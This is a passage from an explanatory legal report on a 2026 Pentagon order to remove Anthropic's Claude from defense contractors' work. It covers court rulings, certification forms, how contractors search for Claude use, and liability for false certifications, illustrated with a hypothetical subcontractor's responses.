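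By July, contractors were receiving requests from several sources. Mayer Brown's *DoW's Anthropic Ban Goes Live* (2026) advised companies not to treat any of them as self-executing. The firm suggested checking who had sent the request, whether it cited a contract, clause or memo, and which supply chain clauses the contract contained. Some requests arguably went beyond the contractor's obligations, especially if the contract had no such clause. If the scope was unclear, the firm recommended asking the contracting officer or prime contractor to confirm the scope and legal basis before making a change that would be hard to reverse.

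A contractor may have good reason to cooperate with an overbroad request even if it has the legal right to resist. Under Section 4713, the FASCSA provision, the Pentagon can find that a contractor relying on a designated supplier is not a "responsible source" for future awards (A&O Shearman, *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues*, 2026). A contractor that depends on the next award may therefore choose to remove Claude, or to explain carefully why its remaining use is outside the contract, rather than argue over whether the notice was binding.

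### What counts as a product, a use and an adequate search

The memo leaves undefined several terms that a contractor needs to understand before it signs anything.

The word "product" is easy to apply to a Claude subscription or a delivered system that sends questions to the model, but harder to apply to things Anthropic made but did not sell to the contractor. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer at McCarter & English, told Alper that companies may struggle to ensure that their software contains no open-source code from Anthropic. Such code is free to copy and can enter a program through other software. AFRL's wording was broader than the memo's title, covering "products or services" from Anthropic and its subsidiaries and affiliates.

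It is unclear from the published accounts of the memo's terms whether the ban covers output Claude has already produced, including code. The trade associations told the court that companies often cannot tell which lines or components came from Claude, and that such code cannot be cleanly extracted once it is embedded. If the ban covered that code, some contractors would have to rewrite software without knowing which parts to rewrite. An order to remove "products" more naturally refers to the tool than to its past output, but a cautious contractor would want its customer to confirm that in writing.

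The same difficulty affects the word "use." TechNet and its co-authors said the question for their members was whether Claude was "touching, in any way, anything we do to perform this contract." Their members use Claude to test the security of existing products, find software vulnerabilities and write code, none of which necessarily leaves Claude in what the Pentagon receives.

During the California case, government lawyers agreed that Section 3252 would not prohibit a contractor from using Claude Code, under a general license, to write software for a national security system. A&O Shearman cautioned that the broader test in FASCSA, the other law, might still cover this use. The memo does not distinguish between the two laws, so a contractor could not safely rely on the government's concession when certifying compliance with the memo.

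A company that drafts a bid with Claude is not yet performing the contract it hopes to win, but *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products* (2026), from the law firm Taft, warned that contractors might need to disclose or undo the use of Claude in preparing proposals to avoid inaccurate certifications. This concern makes most sense if a certification covers the company's work for the Pentagon generally. A certification limited to performance of a named contract should not cover the bid.

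The memo calls for full compliance without saying how a contractor should establish it. The FASCSA clause, by contrast, requires a "reasonable inquiry" but not an audit. Taft recommended checking for direct connections to Claude, for Claude inside third-party platforms, developer tools and AI "copilots," and for its use in internal tools that process federal data. Breaking Defense noted that even compiling an accurate inventory can be complex because so many software companies subcontract to or partner with one another.

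A sensible certification claims only what the company's search supports. Where a request is too broad, Mayer Brown suggested a tailored response that identifies the contracts the company reviewed, the scope of the review and any assumptions it made. Such a response claims less than "full compliance," and a contracting officer might reject it, but the company can sign it truthfully.

### Exemptions

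Davies reserved to herself the power to let anyone keep using an Anthropic product past the deadline. Exemptions are temporary and available only in "rare and extraordinary circumstances." The conditions are strict:

- The activity must be mission-critical and directly support national security operations.
- No viable alternative to the Anthropic product may exist.
- The component asking for the exemption must submit a comprehensive risk mitigation plan for approval.

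Oddly, the systems that must stop using Claude first, such as those for nuclear weapons and missile defense, are also the most likely to meet these conditions for keeping it.

A contractor cannot apply directly. The memo refers to "the requesting Component," so a company has to persuade its military customer to make the request. The company can supply the technical case, for instance by showing that replacement models failed at a task the mission depends on, and can help draft the risk plan. But if the component prefers to change suppliers or accept a weaker product, the memo gives the contractor no other recourse. A subcontractor would normally have to go through the prime contractor to reach the component.

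The FAR's FASCSA clause, by contrast, lets a contractor request a waiver itself. The trade associations pointed out that the memo "prohibits waivers" and argued that this significantly narrows the existing procedure. An internal memo cannot repeal a federal regulation, so a contractor whose contract is subject to a FASCSA order could presumably still file a request. But the Pentagon seems unlikely to grant it after its chief information officer ruled out waivers.

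Most everyday uses of Claude by contractors would probably fail the test. A coding assistant or a tool for drafting reports may save a company time, but it rarely supports a military operation directly, and other vendors sell substitutes. The best candidate would be an intelligence system already in use that no other model could yet run adequately. Even then, the memo does not make clear what the contractor should sign, since it would have to certify full compliance on a contract where it was still using Claude with permission.

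Turner expected "a flurry of waiver requests" and thought the exemption provision recognized how hard it is for vendors to certify that Anthropic is gone from their entire supply chain. That difficulty is real, but the exemption is poorly suited to it. A company that cannot trace a piece of open-source code cannot prove that the code is free of Anthropic's products, and it would have trouble showing that the code is mission-critical and irreplaceable to qualify for an exemption. There is no public count of requests to check his forecast against.

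There is also no public report that Davies granted an exemption. On 10 September, Under Secretary Emil Michael told reporters that about 90% of the military's classified work had moved off Anthropic's models and that the rest was on track to move by the end of the month. Vincent, who reported the remarks, mentioned no exemption for the rest. In April, news organizations had reported that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was using Mythos, a new Anthropic model offered for defensive cybersecurity work. The district court cited those reports as hard to reconcile with the claim that Anthropic was a security risk, but did not describe the use as an exemption. The 180-day period had months left in April, so the agency would not yet have needed an exemption to keep using an Anthropic product.

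## March to June 2026: first responses under conflicting court orders

Defense contractors began moving away from Claude before most had received formal notice. On 25 February, two days before Anthropic's deadline to accept the "all lawful uses" terms, the Pentagon asked Boeing and Lockheed Martin to assess their reliance on the model. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called the request a first step toward a supply chain risk designation. *Scoop* also reported that Boeing's defense division had no active contracts with Anthropic, though the division could still have been using Claude through software it bought from other companies.

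### The first companies to move

Lockheed Martin said in early March that it would "follow the President's and the Department of War's direction" and look to other suppliers of language models. It did not cite a contract clause as a reason. It expected "minimal impacts" because no part of its work depended on a single vendor, O'Brien and Toropin reported. The company did not say whether the change was limited to defense contracts, so it may also have dropped Claude from internal and commercial work.

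Government contracting attorneys expected other contractors to remove Claude even though the ban might fail in court (Reuters, *Defense contractors, like Lockheed, seen removing Anthropic's AI after Trump ban*, 3 March 2026). They thought companies competing for a share of a trillion-dollar annual budget would quickly adjust to what the administration wanted.

Some defense startups were already replacing Claude. Alexander Harstrick, managing partner of the investment firm J2 Ventures, told CNBC that ten of the firm's companies had "backed off of their use of Claude for defense use cases" and were replacing it. He said most of them worked on large defense contracts and so interpreted the requirements very strictly. His wording suggests that they kept Claude for other work. But McNamee's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* also described companies telling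 employees to stop using Claude, without mentioning an exception for non-defense projects.

The cloud companies that resell Claude cut off only defense work:

- **Microsoft** kept Claude in its Microsoft 365 office software, its GitHub coding service and its AI Foundry platform for every customer except the Pentagon, according to The Decoder's *Despite Pentagon ban, Google, AWS, and Microsoft stick with Anthropic's AI models*. It relied on its lawyers' reading of the designation.
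- **Google** kept Claude on its cloud platform. A spokesperson gave a similar legal reason in *Tech giants say Anthropic tools will remain available for nondefense work* (2026), saying that the determination did not stop Google from working with Anthropic on non-defense projects.
- **Amazon Web Services** told customers and partners that they could keep using Claude for work unconnected to the Pentagon.

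All three companies earn money from Claude, and Google and Amazon have invested in Anthropic, so they had an interest in reading the ban narrowly. The government later adopted much the same reading in court. Amazon also kept Claude available in GovCloud, which civilian agencies also use. Defense contractors could still select Claude there, but had to check for themselves whether their contracts allowed it.

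None of these companies announced that it was removing Claude from purely commercial work. Those that acted in the first week of March went beyond the requirement mainly by acting early, since Hegseth had given the Pentagon itself six months. But one law firm quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's Clash With Pentagon Puts Legal Tech Vendors on Edge* (2026) told contractors to expect questions from customers on their government contracts outside defense too. The Pentagon then ordered contractors, including major defense firms, to report their reliance on Anthropic and start winding it down, according to a Reuters article in Air Force Times.

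### The injunction of 26 March

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) blocked part of the ban while Anthropic's lawsuit continued. Judge Rita Lin barred the Pentagon from enforcing Hegseth's post or the Section 3252 designation, and from "issuing or maintaining" contractor instructions that carried out either one. The order also barred other agencies from enforcing Trump's directive. Lin delayed the order for seven days, so it took effect on 2 April.

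Lin found that Anthropic was likely to prove that the government had punished it for its speech, had given it no proper chance to respond and had exceeded its powers under Section 3252. She reasoned that this law deals with the risk that an adversary will sabotage a national security system. It does not let the Pentagon designate an American vendor for publicly criticizing its views, according to Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* (2026).

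Kilpatrick's *Anthropic Granted Preliminary Injunction by Federal Court Regarding "Supply Chain Risk" Designation* reported that government lawyers conceded during the case that the Pentagon did not intend to terminate contractors for a commercial relationship with Anthropic separate from their Pentagon work. Wiley noted that the lawyers also said the Section 3252 designation would not apply to an effort in which Anthropic was not a formal subcontractor. Most contractors get Claude through other companies, so Anthropic is seldom their formal subcontractor. On the government's account, then, the designation probably left much of the defense industry's use of Claude unaffected.

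These concessions were about Section 3252. The lawyers added that the Pentagon could still decide it did not want contractors using Claude, but would have to act on some other basis.

Lin wrote that the injunction did not require the Pentagon to use Anthropic's products or prevent it from lawfully moving to other AI providers. The injunction also did not affect the designation under Section 4713, the FASCSA provision. Anthropic was challenging that designation in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

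The General Services Administration responded quickly to the injunction. On 3 April it restored Anthropic's products to their earlier status, including in its purchasing schedules and in systems that other companies had integrated with Claude. A company with both civilian and defense customers could again offer Claude to the civilian ones.

The government appealed on 2 April. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California, later granted the government's request to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit had decided its case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. The injunction therefore stayed in force through June. The courts reached final decisions in August and September.

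### The April memo

Davies issued a second removal memo dated 2 April, the day the injunction took effect. It required Anthropic software to be removed within 180 days, which moved the deadline from 2 September to 29 September. Breaking Defense obtained both memos and found them nearly word-for-word identical. The one key difference was that the April memo no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk."

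That comparison is the best available evidence on whether the April memo kept the 30-day notice to contractors and the written certification. It very probably kept both, because dropping either would have been a major change and Breaking Defense reported no such change. If the 30-day period also restarted, contracting officers had until 2 May to notify their contractors. An official website for reporting compliance confirmed the September date.

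Breaking Defense gave no reason for the reissue. MLex's *US says it's in compliance with injunction blocking Anthropic risk designation* (2026), which summarizes the report that Lin had ordered the government to file, offers a clue. The government listed a Pentagon memorandum to senior leadership dated 2 April among its steps to comply with the injunction, and told the judge that the Pentagon would "continue to transition from Anthropic to other AI providers."

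If that memorandum was Davies's, the Pentagon most likely replaced a memo based on the blocked designation with one that only ordered a change of supplier. That would explain the date and the missing phrase. But MLex did not name the memorandum's author or title. Other agencies complied by circulating copies of the injunction, so the Pentagon could have sent a similar notice on the same day.

Removing the phrase did not settle whether the memo was lawful as applied to contractors. The injunction let the Pentagon choose its own AI providers, but it was less clear whether that freedom included telling a contractor which tools it could use to write a report. To justify such a restriction, the Pentagon could also cite Section 4713 or its power to negotiate contract terms.

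The restart gave contractors 27 more days, but many may not have known. Breaking Defense reported in July that the 29 September date had not been public before. A contractor that relied on press coverage from April to June would still have been planning for 2 September.

### What a contractor still had to do on 9 April

On 8 April the D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2026) denied Anthropic's request to suspend the Section 4713 designation while the court considered the case. The judges did not decide whether the designation was lawful. They accepted that Anthropic would probably lose money it could never recover, but gave more weight to the burden on the military of keeping an unwanted supplier during the war with Iran. They counted use of Anthropic's technology "through contractors" as part of that burden.

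The two courts had considered different designations under different laws. Lin examined whether Anthropic was likely to win, but the D.C. Circuit expressly put that question off and set argument for 19 May. For contractors, this left Claude "restricted under one framework and protected under another," as the technology analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia said in *US court refuses to stay Pentagon's 'supply-chain risk' blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

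The refusal did not add to contractors' duties, because the Section 4713 designation had been in force since March and the injunction had never covered it.

| Source of the restriction | Status on 9 April | Consequence for a contractor |
|---|---|---|
| Hegseth's post | Blocked | Commercial use of Claude could continue |
| Trump's directive | Blocked | Work for the civilian agencies under the injunction could again include Claude |
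| Section 3252 designation | Blocked | The Pentagon could not rely on it to demand removal |
| Section 4713 designation | In force | Anthropic remained excluded from covered Pentagon work |
| April memo | In force | Use on Pentagon contracts had to end by 29 September |
| Contract modifications and subcontract terms | Generally in force | The company had to do what it had agreed to do |

The last row needs qualifying because the injunction left modifications that rested only on Section 3252 open to challenge but did not affect those that cited Section 4713.

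Kilpatrick advised in *Anthropic's Motion for Stay Regarding FASCSA Designation Denied by DC Circuit* that use of Anthropic's products was still barred, but only on Pentagon contracts involving covered systems. That advice is hard to reconcile with a memo that gave contractors until late September. The cautious course was to add no new uses of Claude to Pentagon work, tell the contracting officer about any existing use on a covered system, and get written agreement on when that use would end.

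Whether a contractor also had to report its use of Claude still depended on whether the designation was a "FASCSA order." Wiley wrote in April that the government had issued no FASCSA exclusion order against Anthropic, which supports the view that the designation was not one. A company with the clause in its contract risked little by reporting, but the report would give its customer a record of its use of Claude.

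The D.C. Circuit also questioned how far the Pentagon had gone. It told both sides to address whether the government had taken any specific "covered procurement actions" against Anthropic, meaning exclusions from particular purchases. Yet in the same order, the court wrote that the Pentagon had already prohibited contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor on Pentagon work. If no official had applied the designation to a particular contract, contractors were removing Claude because of a general finding and an internal memo.

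### General Atomics and the Air Force pass the order on

In a brief April notice, General Atomics told its suppliers that the restriction "applies to all Defense Industrial Base (DIB) contracts." It did not limit the restriction to information technology or to software suppliers, so a machine shop making aircraft parts had as much reason to check its use of Claude as a company writing flight software.

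The notice described Anthropic's products as "an unacceptable supply chain risk," a phrase Davies had dropped on 2 April. General Atomics may have been working from the March memo or kept the old wording without noticing the change. The notice gave the period as 180 days but didn't say when it began, so a supplier could have counted from March, from April or from the day it received the notice. The supplier was better off asking its buyer at General Atomics for a date.

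The notice said that it did not authorize a supplier to depart from any order's terms. In some cases a supplier could comply with both the notice and its order, for example by no longer using Claude to draft test reports while still delivering exactly what the order specified. The disclaimer probably also protected General Atomics from suppliers who might otherwise treat the letter as an instruction to change their work and then bill for it.

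The Air Force moved more slowly, issuing its order on 21 May, seven weeks after the April memo. Breaking Defense found no explanation for the delay but suggested, based on the dates, that each level of command needed time to write its own plan. If the 30-day notice period restarted in April, it ended 19 days before the Air Force order.

A contractor that did nothing until the Air Force acted had 131 of the 180 days left and still needed to hear from its own contracting office.

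### Removing Claude early or waiting

The strongest reason to start early was that a court victory for Anthropic might not help a contractor much. Lin had left the Pentagon free to choose other AI providers, and the Pentagon had told her that it would. A company that delayed because it expected the courts to overturn the designation could be right and still have a customer that did not want Claude in the products it bought.

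Time was another reason, at least for delivered systems. Joe Saunders, chief executive of the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a replacement for an existing military system could take 12 to 18 months, Air Force Times reported. Another contractor's estimate was months, and even that could use up most of the 180 days. An office tool with several good substitutes was easy to replace early, which may be why Lockheed could decide so quickly.

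The case for waiting was strongest for companies whose position was the opposite of Lockheed's. The law firm McCarter & English argued in its JD Supra article that overreacting to a designation a court might soon cancel could do as much harm as underreacting to one that survived. The firm was particularly worried about small subcontractors that used AI tools to produce the paperwork for CMMC, the Pentagon's cybersecurity certification for contractors, because some might no longer be able to afford certification without those tools.

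The firm also warned that removing Claude from a system holding controlled unclassified information could weaken the system's security faster than it reduced the legal risk. It advised companies to formally review any such change and to get written direction from the contracting officer before making it, partly because a company that removed Claude on its own initiative would find it harder to recover the cost.

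McCarter & English advised contractors to stay calm before the injunction, when no Pentagon deadline for them was widely known. By mid-April that advice was still sound, but doing nothing had become harder to defend. After a court denied the stay, Kilpatrick took a middle position, recommending that companies make no permanent decisions and keep auditing their use of Anthropic, especially on military contracts.

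Reuters found contractors and officials weighing a similar trade-off between a quick move to OpenAI, Google or xAI and a removal they could reverse if the Pentagon relented. A reversible removal was probably the better choice for most integrators. An integrator could build the connection to a second model, test it on the customer's data and start the security paperwork while Claude was still running. It could then switch when the contracting officer gave written direction, or early enough to meet the deadline if none came. However, it would have to pay to maintain two versions for several months, which a small company might not be able to afford.

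Removing Claude from the whole business was harder to justify, unless a company could not separate its defense and commercial work. By 9 April the government had conceded that contractors could use Claude in work for other customers, and the D.C. Circuit had also described the ban as allowing this.

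## July to September 2026: what contractors were asked to certify

On 9 July, 98 days after the April memo, the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) told its contractors to find and report all use of Anthropic's products in their systems by 1 August and to remove those products by 1 September. Because 1 August was a Saturday, a company that started looking on 10 July had 16 working days to find and report them.

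AFRL's removal date fell 28 days before the Pentagon's deadline of 29 September. Breaking Defense reported that the laboratory wanted the extra time for administrative processing and contract modifications. The buffer was reasonable from the laboratory's point of view, but it took away about a third of the 82 days contractors would have had from the date of the notice under the April memo alone.

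Some contractors had heard earlier. Any company that had already responded to an AFRL contracting representative was told to disregard the July notice, but it still had reason to check its earlier answer against the notice's broad wording.

Companies reported through a publicly accessible online form hosted by Microsoft. Under the stricter reading of the FASCSA contract clause, FAR 52.204-30, companies with the clause in their contracts also still had to meet its three-day reporting deadline.

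AFRL's dates did not necessarily apply to other customers' requests. Mayer Brown wrote on 15 July that agencies, and even offices within one agency, were sending requests with different deadlines, scopes and wording. Some offices asked contractors only to confirm current use, while others demanded a detailed written statement of compliance, or of removal by a specific date. A company with contracts at two Air Force offices could not assume that one answer would satisfy both.

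### The forms

The simplest request was a letter with two checkboxes, on which a contractor confirmed that it "does" or "does not" use Anthropic products or services in performing a contract. Mayer Brown had seen letters worded so that a contractor could arguably check either box. Suppose a letter sent in July reads: "The contractor does / does not use Anthropic products in performance of this contract as of 1 September." A company that still uses Claude but will have removed it by September could defend either answer. It should write down whether its answer describes its use now or on 1 September.

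Prime contractors more often sent their subcontractors long questionnaires. According to Mayer Brown, these typically covered:

- the subcontractor's own use of Anthropic products, models or APIs (the software connections through which one program calls another)
- whether anything it delivers runs on or connects to Anthropic's technology
- whether any of its own suppliers use Anthropic in their part of the work
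- whether it plans to adopt Anthropic products in the future
- whether it can remove them completely, and by when

Many of the questionnaires ended with a certification of accuracy that cited 18 U.S.C. § 1001, the federal false statements law.

Other prime contractors wrote their own certifications. A subcontractor could either certify a "verified absence" of Anthropic products after a comprehensive audit of its internal systems and lower-tier vendors, or certify that it had found such products and attach a plan to remove them all by a fixed date.

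Many companies would fit neither option. A subcontractor that has carefully searched its defense work and found no use of Claude has still not audited every internal system, so it cannot sign the first statement. If it uses Claude only in a product for private customers, it has no reason to promise the removal in the second. Neither option covers a company that keeps Claude for commercial work and stops using it for the Pentagon, a position the government had accepted in court.

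### When a form demands more than the contract

A contractor can compare each demand with the clauses it has agreed to. The right-hand column below lists the duties under FAR 52.204-30, assuming the contract contains the clause and the clause covers the Anthropic designation.

| Demand in a form | Duty under the clause |
|---|---|
| Comprehensive audit of internal systems and lower-tier vendors | Reasonable inquiry into information the company already holds; no audit needed |
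| No Anthropic products on any company system | No prohibited product provided to the government or used in performing the contract |
| Disclosure of plans to adopt Anthropic products | None |
| Complete removal by a fixed date | Report and mitigation; removal once the government has added the prohibition to the contract |
| Assurance about every lower-tier vendor | Clause passed down to subcontractors, who report what they find |

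Some of the contracts had neither this clause nor its counterpart under Section 3252. For those, the April memo might have been the only basis for a form, and it bound Pentagon officials rather than companies.

Prime contractors had an understandable reason to ask suppliers to certify too much. A prime contractor has to certify "full compliance" but cannot see into its suppliers' systems, so a broad form shifts some of the risk to the suppliers. Habit may also have played a part, since companies have for years collected certifications under Section 889, the Huawei and ZTE ban. A form adapted from one of those would be too broad, because FASCSA does not cover a contractor's purely internal or commercial business, as a JD Supra article noted.

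A subcontractor that objected to a company-wide form could cite the California case. According to Kilpatrick, the government admitted at oral argument that Hegseth's post, the only source for a ban on all commercial dealings, had "absolutely no legal effect at all." The firm thought the government's admissions would give contractors some protection however the appeal turned out.

On 27 August, five days before AFRL's removal date, the same court struck down the Section 3252 designation and Hegseth's post. The FASCSA designation remained in force, so contractors kept receiving the forms. *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (Lee, Ramsden and Baptista, 2026) advised contractors to check both designations before certifying anything and to answer contract by contract. It warned that the question might differ from one customer's form to another's.

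A subcontractor that signs an overbroad form promising a prime contractor to remove Claude from its whole business may have agreed to a duty that no statute or clause imposed. The promise could remain binding after the designation behind it ends.

### How a contractor searches for Claude

A company has to know where it uses Claude before it can answer any of these forms truthfully. Purchasing records alone are a poor guide because some Claude use never produces an invoice from Anthropic. Business units also often adopt AI tools independently of one another, as National Law Review's *The Government's Attempted Anthropic Ban* (2026) pointed out.

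**Direct accounts** are the easiest to find. The company can check subscriptions, employees' expense claims and its sign-in system. It also has to ask staff about personal Claude accounts, since an engineer who pastes a test report into one is using Claude for the contract.

Finding Claude in **cloud model services** takes a different search. Requests go to Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's servers, so blocking or monitoring Anthropic's web addresses would miss them. The settings in the company's cloud account list the models staff may use, and its logs, if kept, show which model a program called. Searching program files for "claude" and "anthropic" can find the rest, including connections nobody has used for months.

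Contractors usually can't search third-party software from outside, so they have to ask the supplier. McCarter & English, in its JD Supra article, told contractors to write to the outside firms that run their computer systems and security and to get the answers in writing, because many contractors get Claude through platforms those firms share among customers. National Law Review added the question of whether the customer can turn Claude off or select another model. The supplier's reply also helps the contractor word its certification. If a platform offers Claude among six models and staff have only ever used another one, the platform contains Claude as an option, but the contractor has not used it.

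PromptArmor's *Anthropic Alternatives for Government Contractors* distinguished Anthropic's own tools, such as Claude Code, from its models, which other companies' products can also call. GitHub's coding assistant is one such product. A license for it shows that a programmer had access, but not which model they chose, so the contractor also needs the administrator's settings or usage records.

Lower-tier suppliers have to run the same search and report back. Their answers are only as reliable as their searches, so a contractor should ask what each supplier checked and when. A bare "no" from a supplier that never asked its software vendors is weak evidence, though the contractor may have nothing better by the deadline.

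Once the company has the list, it can sort the uses into contract, shared and commercial, as Mayer Brown advised. Most of the arguments are about the shared tools, and the company may have to look at what staff asked them.

Some companies made this easier with stopgaps, such as freezing new Claude deployments, which kept the list of uses from growing during the search. R&D World described research organizations that did this, and also tightened access and separated accounts, while their compliance officers tried to work out which uses counted.

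Contractors also received advice that understated the urgency. On 3 August, National Law Review published recommendations that it presented as preparation in case the restrictions were "ultimately reinstated or modified." The search it recommended was sound, but the FASCSA designation had never been suspended, and a contractor that relied on the article for timing would already have missed AFRL's reporting deadline by two days.

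### Code that Claude wrote

For software companies, whether their programmers could keep coding with Claude was a harder question than where Claude was running. Schultz Neto, of the software company Labrynth, told Washington Technology (*Vendors struggle to navigate the Anthropic ban's fallout*, 2026) that Labrynth had built its products on Claude and had moved the customer-facing ones to Google's Gemini. None of the products it sold still used Claude, but the company was still worried about its programmers' use of it.

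The answer depends first on which law applies. The government conceded in March that Section 3252 did not stop a contractor from writing Pentagon software with Claude Code. The Pentagon's rules for that law concern information technology "purchased for inclusion in a covered system," and a contractor that uses Claude Code to write part of a targeting program has not bought Claude to include in that program.

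That concession had limited value by July. It concerned the designation that the California court had already blocked, and it left the Pentagon free to restrict coding with Claude on some other basis. The April memo, which banned use in Pentagon-related work, looks very much like such a restriction.

The designation still in force is based on FASCSA, which is less favorable to programmers, as A&O Shearman had warned. The firm thought only an aggressive interpretation would cover Claude Code. That interpretation doesn't seem very aggressive when the contract is for software, because the clause covers use in performing the contract, and the contractor performs it by writing code.

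A programmer who stops using Claude on 15 August is no longer using an Anthropic product on the contract, though the code Claude wrote in July is still in the program. That code runs without Claude, and Anthropic's commercial terms give the customer ownership of it. Neither Wiley nor A&O Shearman concluded that contractors had to remove code Claude had already written. That fits the more natural reading of an order to remove "products," but no official text settles the point.

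Such code is also hard to find, as the trade associations had told the court. Claude Code normally adds a line naming Claude as co-author when it saves a change to a project's history, so a company can search for that line. But users can turn the feature off, and code copied from a chat window has no mark. A company can usually establish little more than which projects had access to Claude and when.

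A company's answer therefore depends on how the form is worded. A company that used Claude only to write code for its program can answer no if the prime contractor asks whether the deliverable "is powered by or integrated with" Anthropic's technology, but it has to answer yes if asked whether it used Anthropic products to develop the deliverable.

### Open-source code from Anthropic

Open-source code raises the reverse problem, because a product may contain code Anthropic wrote without using Claude. The most common case is probably the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard message format that lets AI systems exchange information with other software. According to National Security Agency guidance, Anthropic popularized MCP as an open-source framework in November 2024, and many AI systems now use it. A product can use MCP with a model from OpenAI or Google without connecting to Anthropic.

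A company that writes its own software to follow the published standard has used an idea from Anthropic but none of its code. If the company copied in Anthropic's MCP code library, its product contains code that Anthropic wrote. It is doubtful that Anthropic still "provides" that code, because anyone can copy it for free and Anthropic donated the protocol in December 2025 to a foundation within the Linux Foundation, which manages shared software projects.

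The NSA guidance offers recommendations to organizations adopting MCP in high-stakes settings, so at least one part of the Pentagon seems to regard the protocol as something to secure rather than avoid. But the guidance doesn't settle whether the ban covers MCP. Neither the Pentagon nor the law firms advising contractors appear to have published a conclusion on how the ban applies to open-source code.

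Officials said they objected to depending on a supplier that might restrict or disrupt a model. A code library copied to the contractor's own computer does not depend on Anthropic, and the contractor can read and change every line. That is a good argument for leaving such code outside the ban, but it does not justify signing an unqualified statement that a product contains nothing from Anthropic. A contractor with MCP components can list them separately, explain that they do not call Claude, and ask the customer to confirm in writing whether the ban covers them.

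### Liability for a false answer

Two federal laws matter most when a certification turns out to be wrong, and they require different states of mind.

The criminal law is Section 1001, which covers anyone who "knowingly and willfully" makes a materially false statement, or conceals a material fact, in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction. A statement is material if it could influence an official decision. The signer must have known the statement was false, and "willfully" generally means the signer also knew that making it was unlawful. The maximum sentence is usually five years in prison. The law applies even if the form doesn't cite it, and it can cover a subcontractor's statement to a prime contractor about a federal contract.

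The False Claims Act makes a company civilly liable if it knowingly submits a false claim for payment to the government, causes someone else to submit one, or makes a false statement material to one. "Knowingly" covers actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance of the truth and reckless disregard for it, and the government does not have to prove intent to defraud. A company that loses pays three times the government's damages, plus a penalty for each false claim. Private individuals can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the recovery, so a programmer who knows that Claude is still in use could start a case.

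A wrong certificate breaches the Act only if there is a claim for payment and the falsehood matters to that payment. A company that certified removal in August and then sent monthly invoices could face a dispute over each invoice.

Mayer Brown warned that a "careless or incomplete" answer on a form citing Section 1001 could create real legal risk. Carelessness alone should not lead to a conviction under that section. A careless answer poses a greater risk under the False Claims Act, if it is careless enough to count as reckless.

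Consider three managers who each certify that a contract involves no Anthropic products, and who are each wrong:

- The first knows that the team still uses Claude Code. She has exposed herself under Section 1001, and her company under both laws once it bills the government.
- The second has heard that the team uses it and signs without asking. This is close to a textbook case of deliberate ignorance under the False Claims Act, and a prosecutor could argue that avoiding the truth amounted to knowing it.
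- The third checked accounts, cloud logs and suppliers, and relied on a vendor's written answer that proved false. She very probably has not broken either law, although her company may still have breached its contract.

The third manager differs from the second in having a record of the search. McCarter & English recommended opening a response file on the first day, with every decision dated and approved in writing. The firm meant the file to support good-faith compliance and the recovery of costs, but it is also evidence that a signer was not reckless.

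A contractor that lies on a certification cannot defend itself by arguing that the ban is illegal. In *Bryson v. United States* (1969), the Supreme Court upheld a Section 1001 conviction without deciding whether the government had been entitled to demand the statement. A contractor that considers a form unlawful can challenge it, decline to sign or qualify its answer.

### Three forms in one week

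Mayer Brown expected some companies to receive several materially different certifications in the same week. Take a hypothetical 60-person subcontractor that writes software for sensors. In the week of 13 July, three prime contractors write to it, and each wants an answer by the end of the month. The company starts its search on Monday and finishes on 24 July, with these results:

- On the first subcontract, for radar test software, it finds no use of Claude. All the suppliers involved have confirmed in writing that they use none.
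- On the second, for an image-processing module, it discovers on Wednesday 15 July that two programmers have been using Claude Code through Amazon Bedrock. It cuts off their access on 17 July. The module does not call Claude, but contains some code that Claude wrote.
- On the third, for a maintenance database, it finds no Claude in the software or in the tools its programmers used. Staff log faults in a help-desk program, however, and the vendor has not said whether that program uses Claude.
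- It also sells a crop-survey product to private farms. That product runs on Claude, through separate accounts.

The first prime contractor asks, in a checkbox letter, whether the company uses Anthropic's AI to perform the subcontract. The company can check "does not." It adds a sentence giving the date of its review and the subcontract the review covered, so that nobody later reads the answer as a statement about the whole business.

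The second has sent a questionnaire with a Section 1001 certification. The company answers that its programmers used Claude Code on the work until 17 July. It discloses that part of the module's code came from Claude, but states that the module does not run on or connect to Claude. This disclosure removes any suggestion of concealment, even though a bare "no" to the question about deliverables might be literally true. The company also says that it will not use Claude on this subcontract but will continue to use it in the crop-survey product.

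The company may have had a deadline before the questionnaire's. If the second subcontract contains FAR 52.204-30 and the clause covers the designation, the company's report was due on Monday 20 July, three business days after the discovery.

The third prime contractor has sent the two-option form. The company has not audited all its internal systems, and has found nothing in its defense work that it could promise to remove. It checks neither option and sends a letter instead:

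> This letter answers your request of 14 July about our subcontract for the maintenance database. We have not selected either option on your form, because neither describes our position. From 13 to 24 July we reviewed the company accounts, cloud logs, program files and development tools for this subcontract, and questioned the staff who work on it. We found no use of Anthropic products in the software we deliver to you or in the tools we used to write it. We do not yet know whether the help-desk program our staff use to log faults uses Claude, because its vendor has not told us. We stopped using the program for your work on 20 July and will write again when the vendor replies. We did not check open-source components for code written by Anthropic, and did not review systems unrelated to this subcontract. We use Claude in a commercial product, through separate accounts, and intend to continue.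 If you need a wider review, we would need to know which clause or directive requires it and to discuss its effect on cost and schedule.

The letter is an example of the tailored response that Mayer Brown recommended. The prime contractor may still insist on one of its two options, because identical forms are easier to defend to the government than individual letters. The company would then have to pay for the audit, negotiate narrower wording or risk losing the subcontract.

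The company's three answers are all true, though they look inconsistent. It should keep all three with the search results, because a customer or investigator who sees only two may suspect that one is false.

Suppose the help-desk vendor replies on Wednesday 5 August that its program uses Claude to draft suggested answers. The company has to correct its letter to the third prime contractor. If that subcontract contains the FASCSA clause, the company should also send a report by Monday 10 August. It also has to check whether anyone used the help-desk program to log a fault from the radar work, because the mark it made on the first form depends on the answer.

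## Replacing Claude with another vendor's model

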